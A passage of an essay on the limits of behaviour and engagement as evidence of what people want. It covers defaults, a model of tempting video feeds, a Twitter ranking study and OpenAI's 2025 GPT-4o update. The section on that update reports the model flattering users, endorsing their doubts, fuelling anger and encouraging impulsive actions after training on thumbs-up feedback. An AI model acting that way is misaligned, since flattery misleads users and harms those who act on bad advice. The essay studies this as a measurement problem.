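For structural changes, the corrected effect could plausibly be anything from zero to almost 0.5, so the effect of defaults remains uncertain. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections and put the average effect of nudges between −0.01 and 0.08. They name defaults as an exception, but they cite Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent support.

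An average near zero can also hide real effects. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive, and that the corrections reach zero by assuming that true effects are spread symmetrically and that many negative ones went unpublished. Perhaps most nudges instead do very little and a few do a lot. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues had already accepted that some nudges may work, and said they would now title their article "no overall evidence".

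This dispute matters less for studying revealed preference than for governments hoping to steer people. A default that drives people away from an option distorts the record of their choices as much as one that attracts them. If large effects in both directions cancelled out, the average would be zero, but behaviour would still be a poor guide to what people want.

A large replication gives a clearer estimate of one default effect. In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) asked 1,920 Americans to imagine registering in a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. In the original experiment, 82% agreed when the default was to donate and 42% when the default was not to donate. In the replication, the figures were 73.5% and 62.5%, and 69.7% agreed when there was no default. The effect fell from about 0.86 to 0.24 on the scale that Jachimowicz and colleagues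 used.

That choice was hypothetical, but the participants also made a real one about whether the researchers could contact them again. Some answered yes or no to "Notify me about more health surveys", and others to "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys". About half the sample also answered a similar pair of requests about organ donation information.

| Request | Said yes: health surveys | Said yes: organ donation information |
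|---|---|---|
| To receive it | 91.7% | 24.9% |
| Not to receive it | 71.1% | 35.4% |

Most people said yes to both versions for surveys and no to both for organ donation, so acquiescence, the tendency to say yes, cannot explain the results. Just above each request, participants saw a question about whether they were interested in being contacted. Many probably answered that question and overlooked the "NOT". If so, hundreds chose the opposite of what they wanted, which a record of their clicks would not show.

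A default may lose some of its influence over time. Laibson and Beshears (2024) report that automatically enrolling employees in nine American pension plans raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Many employees changed jobs and withdrew their savings. The default therefore affected long-run saving less than it affected joining, but spending a pension after losing a job does not necessarily show that someone dislikes saving.

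### The same viewing time from two kinds of video

Even without a default, people can choose something they would rather not have. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping the host won't refill it. A host who refilled the bowl because the guest had eaten so much would be misreading what the guest wants. Kleinberg et al. argue that online platforms make the same mistake when they treat engagement, such as time spent watching, as a measure of what users want.

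Their model describes a person watching a series of videos. An impulsive side goes straight to the next video whenever the last one was tempting enough. A considered side decides whether to open the app and, whenever the impulsive side loses interest, whether to leave. After a while the considered side has had enough, but the impulsive side may keep the person watching.

Let v be the value of a video the considered side wants, and W the value of doing something else in that time. After each wanted video, the considered side wants another with probability q. Any video tempts the impulsive side to continue with probability p. On average, the person watches 1/(1 − q) wanted videos followed by p/(1 − p) unwanted ones, so

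session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If v is 2 and W is 1, each wanted video adds one unit of benefit and each unwanted one subtracts one. The table compares four possible feeds.

| Feed | q | p | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
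| More tempting | 4/5 | 4/5 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Still more tempting | 4/5 | 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The platform can see how long sessions last but not how much they benefit the user. It can lengthen sessions from five videos to nine by making content either more interesting or more tempting, and its data look the same either way. If it then adds temptation to lengthen sessions to ten videos, the user's benefit is zero. Any more temptation would make visits worse than staying away, so the user's considered side would stop opening the app and engagement would suddenly drop from ten videos to none.

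The platform's only goal in this model is to make users happy, so greed does not cause the problem. Temptation is also not always harmful, because viewing time and benefit can rise together up to a point if more tempting videos are also more valuable.

Kleinberg and colleagues count the considered side's preferences as the person's actual ones. Their model assumes only that these include preferences about whether visits are worthwhile and how much is enough. This is much less than a complete ranking of everything, so Infante and colleagues' criticism of the "inner rational agent" does not clearly apply.

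### Ranking tweets by engagement or by request

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether engagement matched what people said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set was the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown the user, which it chose largely by predicting replies, retweets and similar reactions. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said for each whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

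Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political ones. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (0.24), and it left readers with a worse opinion of those opponents (0.17). Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so judging by time alone, the company would have concluded that users preferred it.

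The researchers then built a third selection from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility greatly reduced it without showing people more from their own side. Asking people what they want improved the feed in some ways, but someone still had to decide whether to satisfy people's considered preference for hearing from their own side.

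The participants were fairly young and leaned towards the Democrats, and each person's preferred ten tweets came from a pool of only about 20. Milli and colleagues also used only one wording to ask about each tweet, so their measure of what users wanted may itself depend on wording. In the Moral Machine, visitors' choices of victim similarly conflicted with their slider settings for social status.

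### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI judged that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also judged that user feedback had probably made the problem worse, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not report how much of the change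 came from the buttons alone.

The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, choices between answers and how much they used it, and the results were good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery, but OpenAI had no test before release that specifically measured whether the model followed that rule.

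A thumbs-up is closer to a one-word survey than to revealed preference, since the user gives up nothing by clicking it, but it does come from someone using the product for their own purposes. It also has a weakness that Kleinberg and colleagues would recognise: agreement is pleasant at once, while the harm from acting on bad advice may come weeks later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice whose results users eventually see, but less when they never learn that the chatbot was wrong to agree with them.

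A developer could compare immediate choices with later judgments by adapting the Twitter experiment. Users would pick between two answers during a conversation, then see both again a week later and say which they would rather have received. Some would change their minds by chance, as people did in the kidney studies, so the developer should look for changes that mostly go in one direction, such as away from flattery.

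### Values that product use leaves out

All these examples concern what people want for themselves, but many rules for AI protect someone else. A shop owner who gets a chatbot to write convincing fake reviews of a rival may give it a thumbs-up and renew the subscription, and the rival's losses don't appear in the chatbot's records. Willingness to pay has the same defect, because it measures the rule-breaker's gain and leaves out the victim's loss.

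People can also sensibly use a product while supporting a rule against that use. A student may have a chatbot write essays because classmates do, and still prefer that no student could. This is not a preference reversal, because the options differ. The student can choose only whether to stop alone, while a rule would stop everyone. Usage data would suggest that the student is satisfied with the product and would not show their support for the rule.

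Non-users leave no such record, even when AI affects them. A job applicant may never have opened the program that ranked their application. People who have quit are just as easy to miss. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a more tempting feed can drive some people away while those who remain watch longer, so average session length rises as the number of users falls.

Heavy users can also outweigh everyone else. If 100 people each rate ten answers a day and another 900 each rate one, the 100 produce 53% of the ratings, though they would have only 10% of the votes in a poll. Giving them that extra weight may be reasonable for deciding where to put a button, but it is hard to defend for a rule that applies to everyone.

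For many policies, there is no choice to observe. People can't choose between two countries that differ only in whether the police use AI surveillance. Even where people can switch between chatbots, the chatbots differ in price, speed and hundreds of behaviours, so someone who leaves one that refuses dosage questions may have left because it was slow.

### What behaviour can check

Behaviour is most useful when the person choosing bears most of the consequences and has tried the alternatives. This is true for much of a chatbot's manner, such as how long its answers are, how often it asks questions and whether it remembers past conversations. A developer should still randomise defaults and wordings, as in a split ballot, or ask users to choose with no option preselected.

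Some kinds of behaviour also reveal more than others. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at whether people come back as well as how long they stay, checking whether longer sessions go with higher satisfaction in surveys, and offering breaks. If many people leave as soon as a break interrupts them, they were probably no longer watching by choice. A setting that someone turns on in advance is especially informative, because the person has thought about it and will experience the results. If a user tells a chatbot to criticise their drafts harshly and leaves the setting on for months, that is better evidence than a single thumbs-up or a survey answer.

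For rules that affect other people, behaviour can test the predictions behind an opinion. In the dosage poll, one respondent may oppose the advice because they expect people who are refused it to ask a pharmacist, while another may support it because they expect those people to turn to a worse website. The company could try two ways of declining, one of which includes a pharmacy helpline number, and see how many users call. Both respondents could use the result to revise their answers, though it would not settle how much risk to accept in return for easier access.

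When behaviour and stated answers conflict, the company should not assume either is right. If most users say they want honest criticism but rate praise higher, the company can show them both results and ask, in more than one wording, which the chatbot should follow.
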